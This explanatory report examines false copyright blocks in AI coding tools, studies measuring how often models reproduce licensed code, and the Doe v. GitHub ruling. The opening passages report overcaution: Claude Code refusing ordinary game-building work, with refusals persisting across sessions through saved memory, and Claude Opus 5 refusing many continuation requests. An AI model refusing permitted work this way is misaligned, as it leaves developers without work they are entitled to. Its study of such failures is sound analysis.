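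The developer said that Claude kept working after the rule reportedly arrived and began refusing only when asked to check whether the rule affected the projects. The refusals then continued in new sessions on the same code. A commenter suggested that the project's saved memory or its Git history, the record of past changes, now contained the refusal. Claude might have read its earlier conclusion each time and repeated it. If so, investigating a possible restriction can make it worse, and starting a new session may not help.

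Anthropic revised the rule within a week. *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* (Morales, 2026) quotes Osmani as saying that Claude Code had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". The statement is stronger evidence of false refusals than a developer's complaint, because it comes from the company that wrote the rule. Under the revised rule, when a user asks Claude to copy an existing game, it offers to build an original one in the same genre. That could suit a hobbyist, but not a client who has commissioned a digital version of a particular wargame.

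Anthropic does not always discourage recreating old games. Anthropic (2026) promoted a recorded talk from its developer conference in which one person used Claude to port a 1999 online game from Visual Basic 6 to modern software. Whether such a port is lawful depends on who owns the game and what permission they have given.

Other complaints from the same weeks have less to do with copyright. Constantin reports that Claude Code's cybersecurity safeguards flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, adds reports of blocked reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates. This can raise both copyright and security concerns, so it is harder to tell what caused those blocks.

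An error message sometimes shows why a request was blocked. In *Claude opus 4.7*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a developer could not get Claude to change a true/false setting or a simple test. According to the error message, Anthropic had blocked the request under its usage policy. The block looks like a mistake, but nothing about it suggests that copyright was the reason. Counting every complaint that Claude "refused to code" would mix cases like this with those involving license files.

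### Gemini stops on users' own documents

Gemini's RECITATION code at least indicates suspected copying. The best-documented complaints come from people who build applications on Gemini and have it read their own or their users' documents. These stops affect the developers' software in the same way as stops on requests for code.

Daniel's *finishReason* describes a legal assistant that summarizes contracts, leases, and police and court reports that users upload. Gemini 3 Flash kept stopping partway through its answers, and the problem was growing. In one case the prompt contained about 255,700 tokens, much of it the exact text of a document, and Gemini stopped after 347 tokens of output. The accompanying message warned that the answer might resemble "existing copyrighted works".

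Daniel considered this a mistake because the documents belonged to the users. The users may not own the copyright, however, since a lease may well follow a form that someone else wrote. A form that thousands of people use is also likely to appear in many places online, so a text-matching system could flag it often. Even so, a tenant who wants a summary of their own lease is unlikely to be infringing copyright.

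Pasting the license into the prompt helped mccoyb, but Gemini stopped even though its prompt already contained much of the document. Daniel asked Google whether supplying so much exact text makes a stop more likely. It plausibly could, because a model may quote at length from a document in its prompt. The two products may also treat text from the user differently.

The second complaint, *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, is about a feature that lets Gemini search a developer's stored files. The developer owned all the files and wanted to query and summarize them. The same prompt triggered a RECITATION stop on every attempt, so a random fault is unlikely.

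The developer was also puzzled that Gemini had used 770 tokens, which seemed enough for a full answer. According to the log, 24 were for the prompt, 162 for the search tool, 584 for the model's reasoning and none for an answer. Gemini therefore appears to have stopped before it delivered any text, whereas in Daniel's case it stopped midway. In both cases the developer received an empty response after the model had done most of its processing.

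The empty response also lacked a field that normally identifies who is speaking, so the software library Daniel used to read Gemini's responses raised a validation error. His application received that error instead of the reason Gemini had stopped, which was recitation. A developer who saw only the error might look for a bug in their own code and never report a copyright block.

### Why a block costs an agent more

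If Copilot's filter discards an inline suggestion, the developer loses a few lines. They are already at the keyboard and know what the code was supposed to do, so they can type it or wait for another suggestion. An agent, however, works through a long series of steps, often unsupervised, and each step may depend on the one before.

Suppose an agent preparing a project for release has renamed some files, updated the documentation and begun to write the LICENSE file when the filter stops it. The remaining steps, such as running the tests and building the package, don't happen. The developer has to work out what the agent changed before deciding whether to resume or start over. Adding the license by hand takes a minute, but checking the agent's other changes could take much longer.

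Agents also tend to write whole files in one tool call, so a filter match on one passage can block the rest of the file too. An inline suggestion contains little besides the matching code, so less is lost when a filter blocks it.

Long tasks also give a filter more chances to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly blocks one response in 1,000, and these errors are independent, a developer who asks for a single response has a 0.1% chance of a false block. An agent that needs 200 responses to finish a task has about an 18% chance of at least one. The rate is hypothetical, and real blocks are not independent, because some tasks involve much more standard text than others. But the example shows how a filter that seems reliable in autocomplete could interrupt agents fairly often.

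A refusal can disrupt work less than a block if the agent explains what it left out and continues with the rest. Claude could finish the release and tell the developer to add the AGPL text by hand. The Conflict Simulations case was worse because the refusals covered the developer's main work and persisted across sessions.

### How often false blocks happen

The license-file reports show that Anthropic's filter has blocked lawful copying in at least two products, Claude Code and Cursor, over about eight months. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody in these threads recorded how many license files Claude wrote without trouble, and people rarely post about successes.

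The number of complaints could also understate how often the error occurs. A developer who hits it once will probably copy the license from a website without reporting it. Others may not recognize the cause, as with Daniel's validation error. Cursor's staff had not heard of cases like Drake's, even though other people had already reported the problem elsewhere.

Several cases also depend on facts that outsiders cannot check, such as who owns a wargame or a set of uploaded files. License files avoid this problem because anyone may copy the text for any purpose, so they would suit a controlled test. Researchers would request the same licenses many times, vary length and license type separately, and record whether a filter or the model stopped each attempt. The Reddit user did a small part of such a test.

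Even a careful test of license files would provide little evidence of how often filters wrongly block ordinary programming. License texts are unusually likely to be flagged as copies because so many projects contain the same wording, whereas a function written for one company's payroll system may exist nowhere else. To estimate false blocks on everyday work, researchers would need a sample of real coding tasks, including some where copying would infringe, so that they could distinguish an accurate filter from one that rarely blocks anything.

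## Experiments on how often models reproduce existing code

Researchers can measure copying without a vendor's help by giving a model part of a published piece of code, or a description of it, and comparing the model's output with the original. Reported rates range from zero to 99%, partly because the experiments count very different things.

### Prompts taken from licensed code

*CODEIPPROMPT* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models, including GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot. Its 179,000 prompts came from about four million licensed GitHub repositories. Each prompt contained a function's opening line and accompanying comment, in one of five programming languages, and the model wrote the rest. Two plagiarism detectors, JPlag and Dolos, then scored the output's similarity to the original code from 0 to 1.

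Yu and colleagues took the higher of the two scores and treated anything above 0.5 as potential plagiarism. To choose the threshold, they had nine experienced programmers each judge 200 pairs of programs. At about 0.5, the detectors flagged more than 90% of the pairs that looked copied to the programmers, and more than 90% of the flagged pairs looked copied to them.

GPT-4 scored 0.61 and Copilot 0.64. These scores are the chance of at least one match with licensed code in a sample of 50 generations, not the share of suggestions that copy it. If each generation has the same independent chance *p* of matching, the chance of at least one match in 50 is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which gives a *p* of about 1.9% for GPT-4 and about 2% for Copilot. The rate for a single suggestion may be lower, because Yu and colleagues describe keeping the best of ten generations for each prompt.

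A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the model memorized the code, either. Yu and colleagues gave CodeGen-2.7B, a small open model, prompts from its own training data, and the chance of at least one match in five generations was 0.98. When they used prompts from two other collections, after removing the code that the collections had in common, the chance fell to 0.33 and 0.26. That is still high for code that apparently wasn't in the training data. Some of these matches may come from duplicates the researchers missed, but many short functions also have one obvious form.

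The same study includes a rare measurement of how blocking affects a model's performance. Yu and colleagues built a filter that checked the output every ten tokens. If the similarity score passed 0.5, the filter stepped back one token and made the model choose another. This kept every score below the threshold, but CodeParrot-1.5B, another small model, solved only 1.46% of a standard set of programming exercises on its first attempt, down from 3.84%. Blocking tokens had led it to worse or incorrect solutions. A modern model would probably find it easier to write the code another way.

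### A stricter test of copying

In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) criticized the assumption that models should never produce licensed code, because open-source licenses allow reuse under certain conditions. They wanted to know whether a model that copies code can also name its license, so they needed a test that would exclude coincidental matches.

They developed it on WizardCoder, an open model with public training data. The model completed 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that did not appear there. Similarity of text could not separate the two groups, because the model sometimes wrote an unseen function exactly as its author had. Xu and colleagues therefore required four things at once:

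- The original function's body has more than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity is above 3, which means at least three decision points, such as loops and "if" statements.
- The text similarity is above 0.6.
- At least one comment is identical.

Comments matter because programmers can phrase a comment in far more ways than they can write a loop. The functions that met all four conditions included 24 from the training data and none from the unseen group. A second round with new functions and an additional model produced 33 more matches, again all from the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers examined those 33 pairs without knowing where the code came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

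The test misses a lot, so the rates below are closer to a minimum. For example, it did not count a WizardCoder output with a text similarity of 0.88 to a 27-line original, because there were no matching comments and too few decision points.

Xu and colleagues then gave 14 models 4,187 functions from widely reused files. The typical file appeared in 54 projects. The models reproduced between zero (GLM-4-9B) and 2.17% (Mistral's code model, Codestral) of the functions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 2.01%, GPT-4o 1.12% and GPT-4 Turbo 0.60%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and each had one attempt per function.

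### Can the model name the license?

Whenever a model reproduced a function, Xu and colleagues asked it for the license. GPT-4o answered correctly 74% of the time, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 never did. The models were weakest on copyleft code. Together, the 14 models reproduced 25 copyleft functions and named the right license for two of them, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet giving both correct answers.

GPT-4o gave the right license for 85% of the permissively licensed functions it reproduced, GPT-4 Turbo for 82% and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 81%, but all three failed on every copyleft function. Xu and colleagues suspect that some vendors suppress any acknowledgment of copyleft code. Guessing could be a simpler explanation for much of this pattern. Apache 2.0 covers about 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would probably do well on permissive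 code and would always be wrong on copyleft code. The models' individual answers would show whether they were guessing.

The payroll company from the Larksort example should not rely on its assistant to identify where the 40 lines came from. If the assistant incorrectly answered "Apache 2.0", the company would add a license notice to a product that it cannot legally ship.

Copyleft functions made up 27% of the benchmark but only 6% of the reproductions. This may be because some developers leave copyleft code out of their training data. StarCoder2's developers excluded it file by file, and their model reproduced no copyleft functions. Copyleft code may also have fewer duplicates online, which would make models less likely to reproduce it. Xu and colleagues did not separate the two causes.

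### The effect of surrounding code

An assistant usually sees much more than the first line of a function. Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, tested how much this extra context matters. They took 7,347 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from 146 popular copyleft projects and asked GPT-4 Turbo to write each one five times. They measured similarity with JPlag and focused on scores above 0.7, because most of the matches they inspected above that level looked suspicious.

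When the prompt included only a method's first line and description, 1.48% of methods had an average score above 0.7 across the five answers, and 3.35% had at least one answer above 0.7. When the prompt also included the rest of the class, these figures rose to 9.73% and 19.50%.

Colombo and colleagues warn of a cascade in which each copied method a developer accepts makes the next suggestion more likely to be a copy. Even trivial code had an effect. They took 631 methods that had already produced matches when the model saw the full class, and showed it only the class's getters and setters, which are short methods that just read or change a stored value. Of the 631 methods, 9.66% had an average score above 0.7, compared with 4.12% when the model saw no other code.

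The cascade is plausible, but the experiment does not show how much of the increase comes from memory. The rest of a class contains its variable names, its helper methods and signs of the author's habits. Given that information, a programmer who had never seen the missing method would also write something closer to the original. Colombo and colleagues did not run the same test on code written after GPT-4 Turbo's training, which would have shown how much similarity to expect without memory.

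One of their examples has a similar problem. GPT-4 Turbo received the first line and description of a method called `minimumBribes`, which solves a puzzle about people bribing their way forward in a queue. Its answer had the same structure as the original and printed the same message, "Too chaotic", which was not in the prompt. The model's training data almost certainly included the puzzle. But people often post solutions to such puzzles, so the model may have learned this one from somewhere other than the copyleft project.

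The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable tokens. Lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced the best-of-five rate from 3.35% to 2.05% but raised the rate based on averages from 1.48% to 1.89%. At zero, the five answers are nearly the same, so the extra attempts add little. The maximum setting of 2 reduced copying somewhat, but high temperatures tend to produce worse code.

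Finally, Colombo and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "not copy any known implementation". The instruction had no significant effect on 233 methods that had produced close matches. They conclude that the model is not aware that it is reusing copyleft code. This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because they did not ask the model about licenses, and there may have been no other sensible way to write some of these methods. The result suggests that a developer cannot prevent copying by adding a sentence to the prompt.

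### Subtracting what a model would have written anyway

Researchers can test whether a match comes from memory with a counterfactual design, which compares two models that differ only in whether they trained on the code. Training a large model twice is too expensive, so Meeus and colleagues instead compared each model with a version saved before its last stage of training.

On the Python collection described earlier, OLMo-3-32B's near-verbatim rate was 1.6% after that stage and 1.2% before it. The more informative figure is the 0.5% of functions that only the later model reproduced. In a sample of 5,000 functions, the rounded percentages correspond to these counts:

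| | Functions |
|---|---|
| Reproduced by the later model | 80 |
| Reproduced by the earlier model | 60 |
| Reproduced only by the later model | 25 |
| Reproduced by both | 55 |
| Reproduced only by the earlier model | 5 |

The 0.5% is slightly larger than the difference between 1.6% and 1.2% because the later model failed on a few functions that the earlier one had reproduced. Over two-thirds of the later model's matches were functions it could already write before it trained on this collection.

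Boilerplate is the main reason to subtract the earlier model's matches. Thousands of programs read their command-line options in nearly the same way, and a competent model will write that code correctly whether or not it has seen a particular copy. A simple similarity test always counts this as reproduction, but a counterfactual test excludes it because both models write it. The subtraction made an even bigger difference for other languages. The earlier OLMo model already reproduced 4.3% of the Rust functions, but across all the models and languages tested, only 0.3% to 1.0% of functions were counterfactually memorized almost verbatim.

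The subtraction can remove too much, because the earlier model may have memorized a near-identical copy of the code in a previous stage. It can also remove too little. Other data in the last stage may have made the model better at programming, so some new matches may come from that improvement rather than memorization.

Outsiders can't run this test on Claude or GPT models because they have no access to versions from partway through training. They can instead use code written after a model's training data ends, which the model cannot have memorized. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, did this with hunks, the blocks of changed lines that make up a software patch. Each model received the first 40% of a hunk and tried to write the rest. A similarity of at least 0.9 to the actual remainder counted as near-verbatim.

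Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the hunks, Claude Fable 5 15.1%, Claude Opus 5 14.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 4.9%. Models from the GPT, GLM and Kimi families reproduced between 1.7% and 9.7%. Nearly all of their matches could be good guesses rather than memorization, because these models scored between 1.5% and 9.0% on newer code from the same repositories. A patch often repeats patterns from the lines just above, which makes its continuation easier to predict than a whole function.

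Unlike most of these experiments, *BOBA* also measured refusals. Opus 5 refused about a third of the requests because it would not reproduce source text verbatim, and its 14.1% copying rate covers only the requests it answered. Counting refusals as attempts that produced no copy would lower the rate to about 9%. Refusals may be less common in everyday programming, where a request to continue some code looks less like a request to recite it, although an editor that offers to finish a half-written change makes much the same request.

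### Functional memorization

To find code that matched the original in behavior but not in text, Meeus and colleagues had a coding agent create ten inputs for each function and run the original and the model's version on them. The agent compared everything the two versions did, including return values, errors raised and files written. A function counted as functionally memorized if at least 80% of the results agreed, the text was not a near-verbatim match, and the earlier model's version did not pass the same test.

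For OLMo-3-32B, between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions met these conditions, depending on the language and collection. C and Rust had the highest rates. The rates for two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, were 0.3% to 0.5%. These are not rates for code in general, because the researchers had used a language model to select functions whose logic an owner might reasonably want to protect.

The two kinds of memorization overlapped little. About 67% of the functions that the text comparison flagged did not behave like the original. They shared boilerplate or documentation with it, or reproduced only part of it. Either kind of test alone would therefore be incomplete.

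Functional memorization is also harder to trace to one owner. Functions in this group had an average of 83 semantic near-duplicates (code with similar logic in different words) in the training data, compared with about 14 for functions the model did not reproduce in either way. The model may have learned a rule from dozens of authors who each expressed it differently.

Running every function takes two to five minutes, which is too slow for a product. The best faster substitute was to ask another language model whether two functions do the same thing. This caught 68% of the functional matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Only about 2% of the functions were true matches, so among 10,000 functions it would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 98. If a vendor used it as a filter, about four in ten of the functions it blocked would not even behave like the original.

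### Whole repositories

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured copying by coding agents that write entire programs. The researchers work at Meta, which makes one of the 13 models they tested. The benchmark has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages, each based on a public GitHub repository. The agent receives a written specification and an empty folder, and must produce a program that passes hidden tests. It has no network access, so it cannot download the original.

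The researchers measured overlap with 12-gram containment. They split the generated code into tokens and take every run of 12 consecutive tokens, moving forward one token at a time. Containment is the share of those runs that also appear in the original:

containment = (runs found in both) ÷ (all runs in the generated code)

Suppose an agent writes a file of 100 tokens, 60 of which are one unbroken passage from the original. The file has 89 runs of 12 tokens, because the last run starts at token 89, and 49 of them fall entirely within the copied passage. If nothing else matches, containment is 49 ÷ 89, or 55%.

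If the agent then changes one token near the middle of the passage, the 12 runs that include it stop matching, and containment falls to 37 ÷ 89, or 42%. If it renames a variable that appears about every ten tokens, containment drops to zero, even though a reader would immediately recognize the code. A low score therefore does not rule out copying, though a high score is strong evidence of shared text.

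Three Claude models had far more overlap than most of the others:

| Model | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight other models | 33.3% or less | 0 | 0 |

Ding and colleagues had no reference model, but the other models serve a similar purpose because all 13 worked from the same specifications. If the specifications left only one way to write these programs, the GPT and Gemini models would have had high scores too, but none scored above 33%. Memorization explains the scores above 90% much better.

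It is less clear why the models differ. Claude Opus 4.6 never passed 50%, but Opus 4.8 passed it on 24 tasks. Anthropic may have changed the training data, or the newer model may retain more of it. The results come from one run per model, so the exact counts would probably vary in a repeat test.

Any output filter Anthropic applied to these requests let through programs that consisted almost entirely of existing code. But developers have reported that the company's filter stopped Claude from writing a standard license file.

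Copying did not clearly help the agents pass. On tasks with more than 50% containment, Opus 5's success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher than on the rest, Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher, and Fable 5's was 0.6 points lower. With only 24 to 30 such tasks per model, a difference of ten points could easily be chance. The hidden tests are new, and an agent must pass all of them, so one that recalls the original mostly correctly can still fail.

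If copying adds little, a model that wrote its own version should do nearly as well, and a vendor could discourage recitation without making its agent much less useful. A filter that cuts off a file halfway through might still make the agent much less useful.

### What exact matching misses

Many tests of memorization ask a model for its single most probable continuation and check whether it is identical to the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method undercounts memorization because it ignores continuations with small changes and does not account for real products choosing tokens partly at random.

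The researchers' main tests use prose, but the arithmetic also applies to code. In one example, they gave Llama 1 13B a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14.3% chance of continuing it exactly. The most probable continuation, at 14.8%, differed slightly from the book. A standard test checks only the most probable continuation, so it would detect no memorization. A third version, also nearly identical, had a 6.7% chance. The three together make up about 36%, and other close variants bring the total to at least 72%, so most attempts would reproduce the passage exactly or nearly so.

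There are too many possible variants to check one by one, so Cooper and colleagues use beam search, which builds many continuations at once. At each step, the program extends the 20 most probable partial continuations and discards the less probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the remaining continuations that are within five edits of the original. This total is a minimum because it leaves out any variants discarded along the way.

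The researchers applied four tests to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. Each passage had a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation.

| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable continuation only | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 1 in 1,000 chance | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The broadest test found about four times as many memorized passages as the narrowest. The rates stayed close to zero on newer Wikipedia text that the model had not seen, so the broader tests were not just detecting predictable sentences.

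The 2.57% includes passages that the model would reproduce only once in 1,000 attempts when the user supplies the correct opening, so it is not the share of outputs that copy Wikipedia. The percentages also can't be applied directly to code, because code is more repetitive than prose, which could produce more coincidental matches, and a model can rename variables without changing what a program does.

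A matching filter would catch some near-verbatim variants. Cooper and colleagues list spacing around punctuation among the typical changes, and Copilot's filter ignores whitespace.

### Why the published rates differ

Published rates of GPT-4 family models reproducing existing code include 0.60%, 1.48%, 19.50% and 61%. These figures do not contradict each other, and results within individual studies show what makes the rates rise or fall.

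Reported rates depend most on whether a study counts single generations or groups of them. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the chance of a match was about 2% for one generation and 61% for at least one in 50. Colombo and colleagues got more than twice as many matches when they counted the best of five answers instead of the average. The same model is therefore much more likely to reproduce existing code at least once when an agent uses it to write thousands of functions than when a developer reads one suggestion.

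The threshold matters nearly as much. In the Colombo study, 3.35% of methods had at least one answer that scored above 0.7, but only 0.88% had one with a perfect score. Adding the rest of the class to the prompt raised the average-based rate from 1.48% to 9.73%.

Models also reproduce different amounts of code on the same test. Codestral reproduced 91 of Xu and colleagues' functions, while GLM-4-9B reproduced none. A low rate can result from poor output. CodeT5-large had the lowest rate in the Yu study, 0.04, because much of what it wrote was meaningless.

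Most of these rates are probably higher than an ordinary developer would see, because researchers test models on popular, public code. They need an original to compare with, and popular code is the most likely to have many copies in the training data.

The figures are most useful for the questions that each experiment was designed to answer:

| Question | Most relevant figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
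| Could repeated requests for a known function produce similar code? | 61% for GPT-4 over 50 generations | Yu and colleagues |
| How often does one attempt produce a copy that is hard to explain as coincidence? | 0% to 2.17% of widely reused functions | Xu and colleagues |
| Can the model name a copyleft license after copying the code? | 2 correct answers in 25 | Xu and colleagues |
| Does similar code in the prompt make a match more likely? | An increase from 1.48% to 9.73% | Colombo and colleagues |
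| How much near-verbatim copying comes from a particular stage of training? | 0.3% to 1.0% of selected functions | Meeus and colleagues |
| Can a recent model finish an existing change from its opening lines? | 19.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 | *BOBA* |
| Does an agent copy when it rebuilds an existing project? | More than half the code on 0% to 16% of tasks | Ding and colleagues |
| How much can a narrow test undercount? | About fourfold, on Wikipedia text | Cooper and colleagues |

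None of these figures shows how often everyday suggestions copy someone's code, because none of the experiments sampled what developers normally ask for. GitHub's usage figures come closer, but they mostly describe autocomplete. The results from Ding and colleagues are more relevant to a company that asks an agent to build something that already exists as open source. With the three Claude models that copied most, between one in eight and one in six programs consisted mostly of text from the original.

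## What courts and regulators have decided about generated code

The best-known lawsuit over copying by a coding assistant, *Doe v. GitHub*, is mostly about missing license notices. Anonymous programmers accused GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI of reproducing their open-source code without their names or license terms. On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of that claim. The judges did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, which is decided under a separate test.

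### The claim about missing notices

The programmers sued under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The section protects copyright management information (CMI), such as an author's name, a copyright notice or the terms of a license. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, lists the three things it forbids: intentionally removing or altering CMI, distributing CMI while knowing it has been altered, and distributing works while knowing their CMI has been removed. The person must also know, or have reason to know, that the act will help or hide an infringement. A plain example would be a company that downloaded Larksort, deleted the header with the author's name and shipped the rest as its own.

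This claim had practical advantages over an ordinary copyright suit. The owner of an American work must register it before suing for infringement. To collect statutory damages, which are set by law and require no proof of loss, the owner must usually have registered the work before the copying began. Section 1202 has no registration requirement, and its statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. According to *Section 1202(b) and AI* (Crusey, 2025), plaintiffs seldom used the section before the recent suits against AI developers. In their first complaint, filed in 2022, the programmers assumed that each of 1.2 million Copilot users had received one unlawful output, and counted three violations per output (a missing name, notice and license). At the minimum of $2,500 per violation, the damages would total $9 billion.

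District Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the other claims in May 2023, including fraud and interference with contracts, as Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* recounts. In June 2024 he also dismissed the section 1202(b) claim because it did not meet an "identicality" requirement. Sinatra (2024) explains in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* that this requires the work missing its copyright management information (CMI) to be identical to the original.

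One of the programmers' own examples helped the defendants make that argument. The programmers described a Copilot function called `isPrime`, which checks whether a number is prime, as "substantially similar" to a function in the book *Think JavaScript*. The defense replied, in a filing that HackerNoon reposted, that output which is only similar is by definition not identical. A prime-number check is also about as generic as FizzBuzz, so it was weak evidence of copying. The programmers had also cited memorization experiments by Carlini and colleagues, but Tigar gave these little weight, partly because the experiments did not involve the programmers' own code.

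### Why the appeal failed

Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered an injury or face a real threat of one. Microsoft and OpenAI argued that the programmers had alleged only hypothetical injuries (Weld, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Ask 9th Circ. To Toss Coders' DMCA Claims*). The appeals court disagreed and found that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Their complaint contained examples of "essentially verbatim" copies of their code, and a court at this stage assumes that such allegations are true. The finding allowed the judges to consider the DMCA claim, but it does not measure how often Copilot copies code.

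The programmers' main argument, the "output" theory, was that Copilot violates section 1202 whenever it reproduces code without the notice. Miller rejected it because nobody can remove a notice from something that never had one. A person who deletes the header from a downloaded copy of Larksort removes that copy's CMI. But when a model generates the same 40 lines one token at a time, the result is what the court calls a new work, which never had a header to delete.

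"New work" here does not mean that the code is original or lawful. Someone who types out a novel from memory also produces a text that never carried a copyright notice, but still infringes the novelist's copyright.

The programmers also had an "input" theory, under which the companies removed CMI from existing copies of the code while preparing it for training. The judges declined to consider this theory because the programmers had forfeited it by not adequately notifying the court that they wanted to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Another plaintiff could raise the theory but would need evidence of how a particular vendor cleaned its data. Some code models have memorized license text, which suggests that their developers did not strip out every notice.

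Judge Tigar had sent the case up early so that the Ninth Circuit could decide whether section 1202(b) imposes an identicality requirement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* lists this as the only question on appeal. The programmers argued in their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) that the defendants had since abandoned the requirement. The court instead based its reasoning on whether copyright management information was removed. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that had filed a brief for the defendants, says that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. A claim can therefore survive a small difference between the works, but proving it takes more than an exact match.

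Two claims for breach of contract remain before Tigar, who had paused the case during the appeal. One is that the companies broke the open-source licenses. The other concerns GitHub's terms of service, which let GitHub copy and analyze users' code to run the site but don't let it sell the code. Both claims could depend on whether the programmers had agreed to let their code be used to train a paid product, and a court might decide that without determining how often Copilot copies code.

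Anthropic cited the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub* decision a day after it was issued, in a suit by music publishers over song lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026). It has also used the decision to seek dismissal of a DMCA claim by the music company BMG, with a hearing in February 2027 (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim*, 2026). Courts outside the western states do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. In December 2025, a New York judge allowed a claim that OpenAI intentionally removed CMI to survive an early motion to dismiss (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*).

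### The dispute over how far section 1202 should reach

Publishers feared that an identicality requirement would make the law easy to evade. STM, an association of scholarly publishers, joined the Authors Guild and two other groups in a brief arguing that the requirement conflicts with the wording of section 1202 and with international treaties. STM stressed that text is especially easy to alter. Code is too, since a model can reproduce it with a variable renamed. The App Association (2025), which represents software developers and supported neither side, also thought Congress had not intended such a requirement.

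The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and CCIA worried about the opposite result, that anyone whose work resembled an older one would have to attach the older author's notice. In the EFF article *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. CCIA adds that individuals who create or share digital content would also have borne the burden.

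GitHub's 2021 study supports this worry, because most of the matches it examined were repeats, lists or standard code. But the Ninth Circuit did not consider the input theory or decide whether training is fair use, so CCIA goes too far in saying that the court "saves AI training".

Before the decision, Bersh (2026) proposed in the *Stanford Law Review* that courts limit section 1202 claims against language models to outputs that exactly match training data, where the violation is clear and technically avoidable. A vendor could meet that standard with a filter much like Copilot's, and would also escape liability if its model changed a single name. The Ninth Circuit's standard is even harder for plaintiffs, because these programmers had alleged some identical copies and still lost.

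### How a court tests code for infringement

In an ordinary infringement suit, the owner must prove that the defendant copied the work, and that what the defendant took was protected expression.

Independent creation is a complete defense to infringement, even when two programs are identical. Owners rarely have direct proof of copying, so courts accept evidence that the defendant had access to the work, together with similarities that coincidence would not explain. Access may be easy to show against a vendor that trained on all public GitHub repositories, but access alone does not prove much. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over the song "Stairway to Heaven", the Ninth Circuit dropped a rule that had let plaintiffs with strong proof of access offer weaker proof of similarity.

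The court then sets aside whatever nobody can own. The usual method for software comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 decision by an appeals court in New York. The judge divides the program into levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines, and at each level filters out:

- ideas and methods
- steps that efficiency dictates
- elements that outside conditions dictate, such as a file format or standard programming practice
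- material in the public domain

The court then compares what is left and asks whether the similarity is substantial. The Ninth Circuit uses a similar process and requires the works to be nearly identical where there were few ways to write something.

Suppose an assistant writes this loop for the payroll company, and the same three lines appear in somebody's GPL project:

```python
total = 0
for entry in entries:
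    total += entry.hours
```

The match is poor evidence of copying, since thousands of programs add up numbers this way. Even if the owner could prove copying, the court would filter out the starting value, the loop and the addition, as well as the names, which only describe what they hold, and would have nothing left to compare.

A longer, more distinctive routine could come out differently. Suppose the GPL project also has 60 lines that reconcile conflicting records from several time clocks, and the assistant reproduces nearly all of them, including a joke in a comment and a variable misspelled `recieved_at`. The joke and the misspelling would be strong evidence of copying. A court might then treat the rest roughly as follows:

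| Part of the routine | Lines | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records in the clock maker's file format | 14 | Mostly filtered out, because the format dictates it |
| Standard library calls and error checks | 10 | Mostly filtered out as common practice |
| A well-known method for finding overlapping shifts | 8 | The method is free to use, and the wording may be protectable if there were other ways to write it |
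| The author's own categories of conflict, arrangement of checks, and comments | 28 | Mostly kept |

If the assistant's version contains most of the last 28 lines, the owner has a strong claim. But courts do not apply a fixed number or percentage, and two judges might sort these lines differently. The claim would be much weaker if the assistant had followed the same rules for resolving conflicts but written and arranged the code in its own way. Changing only the names would not be safe, because an owner also controls derivative works. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.15 Copyright Interests* defines these as works that recast, transform or adapt an earlier one.

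A matching filter skips most of this analysis. It compares text without first removing the parts copyright doesn't protect, so it could flag the three-line loop but miss the 60-line routine if a few names had changed.

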